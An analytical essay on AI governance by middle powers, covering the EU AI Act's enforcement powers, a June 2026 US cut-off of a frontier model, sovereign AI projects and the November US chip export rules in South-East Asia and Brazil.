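Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 concern what someone does with an AI system and only 24 concern what the system is able to do. One deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None bans a model for its hacking ability, which was what alarmed American officials in June. (The study leaves out defence and national security rules, many of which are secret, so such a ban could exist there.)

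Governments have been more willing to fund AI testing than to give the testers any power. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AISI tests the models that companies choose to submit and can't force companies to change them.

These counts cover what documents require, which can differ from what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Banks in the UAE could lose their licences if they ignored the central bank's guidance on AI, although it isn't formally binding. Such informal pressure seems unlikely to affect a developer in California that holds no licence in either country. The EU also does well in the counts partly because its law was one of the sources the researchers used to build their categories.

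Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted much tougher bills that would bind developers, but none has passed. Chile's bill closely follows the EU's law, and two experts expected it to go no further in its present form. Universities, companies and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported it.

### What Europe can demand from a developer

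The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. Developers of such models must test them for weaknesses by attacking them, reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

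RUSI contrasts the European law with the American executive order of June. Both let a government examine a frontier model, but anyone can read in the European law when officials may ask for access, while the American threshold is classified.

There is little evidence yet of how well the EU's enforcement powers work. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026 under the Act's timetable. As of early December, it isn't known to have formally evaluated a model or fined a developer under these articles. The AI Office has been hiring help. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, advises it on measuring the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that the office has too few resources for its job and that companies may end up leading the work as a result.

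The most detailed safety requirements are in a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Under the code, outside evaluators should get "appropriate access" to models, but it doesn't define the term. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. This may explain why Britain's institute, which has no regulatory powers, has gained access more easily.

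The events of June exposed a more basic limit of European law, which lets the Commission inspect a model or keep it out of Europe but doesn't entitle Europeans to use one. If the AI Office had asked to evaluate Fable 5 on 15 June, it would have found that Anthropic had switched the model off three days earlier. The American order also barred the company from giving access to foreign nationals, which would include nearly everyone at the AI Office. The Commission could have threatened a fine, but a company with conflicting orders from two governments will probably obey the one with power over its staff and servers.

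### National models and the June cut-off

The order reportedly applied even to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. AISI lost access too, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*, although it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Naomi Unkelos-Shpigel, an Israeli software researcher quoted in Ynet's *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test*, had used the model for a day and a half. She complained that it disappeared without warning or a clear timeline for what came next.

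European leaders had an early chance to object together at the G7 summit in Evian that month, where they met Trump and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. RUSI reports that they didn't discuss the order and that nothing conclusive came of the meeting.

Many commentators expected the cut-off to push governments towards "AI sovereignty", meaning AI that no foreign government can take away. Most of the projects they point to were already under way:

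| Project | What it is | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Models from a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi | First released in 2023 |
| SEA-LION | Singapore's models for South-East Asian languages | First released in 2023 |
| Latam-GPT | A Latin American model linked to the region's first supercomputing centre | Chile's president announced it in February 2026 |
| European Technological Sovereignty Package | An open-source strategy and a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure | Announced by late June 2026, but in preparation earlier |
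| British "fully sovereign frontier AI model" | A plan by an industry coalition that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK | Announced by late June 2026 |
| EU centre for testing AI | A Commission promise to fund the capacity to evaluate models by 2027 | 7 July 2026 |

The Commission can't have drafted its package of laws in a few days, so the June order didn't cause it, but the order gave the package's supporters a better argument. The testing plan, which came after the order, would help Europe assess other people's models but wouldn't replace a model that Washington had switched off.

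The British plan is the most ambitious if "frontier" has its usual meaning. Finishing a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. The coalition would have to repeat this with more chips each time the frontier moved. A smaller model might still be good enough for the armed forces or the health service, and in an emergency it would be much more useful than a better model that Britain couldn't use.

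Chinese open-weight models are a cheaper form of insurance. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national programme builds on it. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. The adoption of Chinese models also predates June, and much of it is due to price. A government that relies on them still depends on China for new versions, which Beijing's draft export rules might block.

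The November rule then made it harder for some governments to act on the lesson they had drawn from June. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the rule would affect anyone who wants to own chips, including research institutes and sovereign AI projects, more than those who rent from an American cloud company. In five countries, local companies now need a licence to receive advanced chips, but American companies are exempt as long as their shipments are reported. The easiest way to get computing power there is therefore to rent it from American companies.

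### The five countries on the November list

Within hours, Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports that may hit data centres*. The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks in Singapore. He said the government knew exactly how data centres there used their chips, and that most chips sold through Singapore never entered the country. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only 1% of the chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance and Cooperation*.

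Wong also said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, though it acts against companies that use Singapore to get around them. There is some evidence that it does. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed, a local data centre company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American inspectors visited the company that June. Megaspeed says its business was lawful. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigation despite repeated requests.

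Malaysia had also cooperated. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to move high-performance American AI chips through the country, as The Decoder reported in *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. BIS still put it on the list. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply. On 24 November, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, and three of the seven listings were in Malaysia. In response, the Malaysian government told operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the companies.

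Malaysia has a lot to lose, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). It also gets more investment from the United States than from China, which makes defying Washington expensive. The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026) reported that shares in two Malaysian companies that build data centre infrastructure fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement. Thailand has about $22.6 billion invested in data centres, while Malaysia has approved $95 billion since 2021. It is less clear how the Thai and Indonesian governments will respond.

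Brazil's government was calmer. Unnamed officials told Folha de Pernambuco (*Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*) that the government might negotiate or contest the rule, but that the rule hadn't caused much concern. They recognised that the United States has broad control over the supply of these chips. The government set up a task force to measure the effects, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips de IA* (2026). The Brazilian software industry was more worried, because the exemption for American-owned data centres puts Brazilian competitors at a disadvantage.

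The UAE wasn't on the list, but by July it had negotiated entry to the group of trusted partners, so BIS will normally grant the licences it needs.

None of these governments is known to have retaliated, but China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests, according to Veja's *O recado da China sobre nova restrição ao acesso a chips americanos*. If Beijing directs those measures at the countries that comply, Malaysian and Singaporean companies could break one government's rules by following the other's.

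### Regulation, supply chains and brokerage

People who think middle powers can shape AI have at least three theories of how. One is that they can act as a regulatory bloc. A developer might ignore Chile or Kenya, but giving up Europe, Japan, Brazil and India together would be expensive. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises show middle powers are stronger when they act together.

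The theory has a precedent in European privacy law. Companies had to rebuild the systems that handled personal data, and many then applied the European standard everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether this can happen again. Some think it can't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers some extra paperwork. Others think it can, because following the EU's code means changing the model itself, and keeping a separate version for each market costs too much. The second view seems right for safeguards that come from training, but developers can more easily vary filters on a hosted service by country, or choose not to launch in a particular one.

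A bloc would also need common rules. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations faces the EU's strictest duties but falls outside South Korea's, which start at 10^26 and have two further conditions. Most of the other jurisdictions define general-purpose AI by a written description or by what it produces, so they have no computing threshold to align. They could still share evidence, for example by passing any records they keep of AI incidents to the EU's AI Office, which has powers they lack.

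The supply-chain theory relies on inputs that the leaders can't easily replace. In the strongest example, the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to let ASML sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which has probably set Chinese chipmaking back by years. But it did this at Washington's urging, and nobody has shown that the Netherlands could use the same machines against the United States, which supplies some of their parts and protects the Netherlands through NATO. Weaker leverage has so far achieved little. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) refers to a Brazilian offer of minerals in return for chips, but the offer didn't keep Brazil off the November list.

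This kind of leverage may not last. In an interview on the podcast High Variance, Leicht discussed how much influence the Netherlands really gets from ASML and why middle powers may have only a few years to act.

The third theory is that some states can gain influence by dealing with both sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls them "technological swing states" and argues that research on the superpowers overlooks their role. A swing state can host American chips and Chinese customers, stay vague about its loyalties and perhaps carry messages between the two governments. Each superpower then has a reason to treat it well, because it fears losing it to the other.

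Singapore and Malaysia came closest to this, and the November rule was aimed at that arrangement. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies to choose sides*, by Okun and Viterale, reports that South-East Asian governments have asked Washington and Beijing for more than a decade not to make them choose. It quotes Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies as saying that Washington's message to anyone who wants advanced American chips is now that they "can't have Chinese customers, period". He exaggerates a little, since a data centre can still serve Chinese customers below the threshold or with a licence. But a broker needs both sides to value its neutrality, and American officials evidently saw this neutrality as a gap in the controls.

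### Leicht's objection

Leicht, who expects governments to lock down frontier AI at home, is also the best-known critic of the idea that other countries can restrain it from outside. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), he described how safety organisations had pushed for strict laws in Europe and Britain, looked for ways to pressure Washington and sought signatures for a treaty. These efforts all depended on using middle powers "as a lever to affect US development", a hope he called "growing untenable".

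Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasons. Europe has repeatedly delayed parts of the AI Act, and enforcing it against American developers is politically risky. No treaty can bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Earlier European technology laws could spread abroad because few politicians were paying attention, but more now pay attention to AI. He thinks countries without a frontier developer should worry first that they suffer the disruption AI causes and get little of the profit.

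Leicht's alternative is for middle powers to import the best AI systems and adapt them to their governments and economies. He urges them to import in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, and Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI. The June order showed the danger of relying on imports. Leicht had warned on 13 May that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

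According to Reed, he has also proposed that allied democracies build frontier models together, for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, well under half of the $300 billion that the largest American cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. A group of rich countries could afford it, but they would need years to build the data centres. Most of the chips would be American designs, so the US government could obstruct the project if it did not want a new competitor.

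Schwab and colleagues reply that middle powers have already made the change Leicht wants, because most of their rules cover how people use AI and few cover how companies build it. They are right, but they concede most of his point. It also isn't clear that governments chose this approach, since they may have regulated banks, courts and websites because those were the only organisations they could reach.

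Their better reply is that a government can do more at home without waiting for a treaty or trying to slow American development. It could give its testers the power to act on their findings, which they now lack. Britain, for example, could let AISI suspend sales of a model to British hospitals until the developer fixed a dangerous flaw. The developer could leave the British market instead, so the threat would work best for a large market or for several countries acting together. Hospitals would also sometimes go without a useful tool. But a law like this would make a model safer where people use it, even if it had no influence on the US government.

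Leicht is right that no middle power can currently make the United States slow down. These governments' capacity to test models or inspect data centres still has value, because the United States and China would need others' help to police any limit they eventually agreed on. But most of the wider effect of that capacity depends on whether those two countries agree to a limit.

### Which responses changed American or Chinese policy

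The UAE had the clearest success, winning better treatment through its own negotiations with Washington. It did so without joining a regulatory bloc or passing a strict AI law, and its Falcon models were probably not the reason. Allied governments can also claim some credit for the end of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but Nvidia and other companies were lobbying against it too, so it is impossible to say how much the governments' protests mattered.

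There is no comparable evidence that foreign protests shortened the June cut-off. The first exemptions went to American organisations, and Commerce lifted the rest of the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. Plans for sovereign models could not have helped, since none offered a replacement within those 18 days. The EU's powers over developers haven't visibly changed either government's policy, although the code of practice may have changed how its signatories test their models.

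Chinese policy is harder to trace because Beijing explains little of it. The Dutch refusal to license ASML's machines has limited the chips China can make. Malaysia and Singapore are helping to enforce American rules, which may now limit the computing power Chinese companies can rent. Neither is known to have made Beijing more cautious about AI, and both give it another reason to build its own chips. Shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by 7% after the November announcement, while Alibaba's fell by 5%.

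It is not yet clear whether Singapore's approach will work. On 17 November its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for export controls, and they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for trusted access. Cooperation could help, since it is one of the factors BIS weighs in each licence application, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). Foreign governments can also comment on the rule before the January deadline. If Singaporean companies start getting licences faster than Brazilian or Thai ones, middle powers will learn that they can influence American controls by helping to enforce them.
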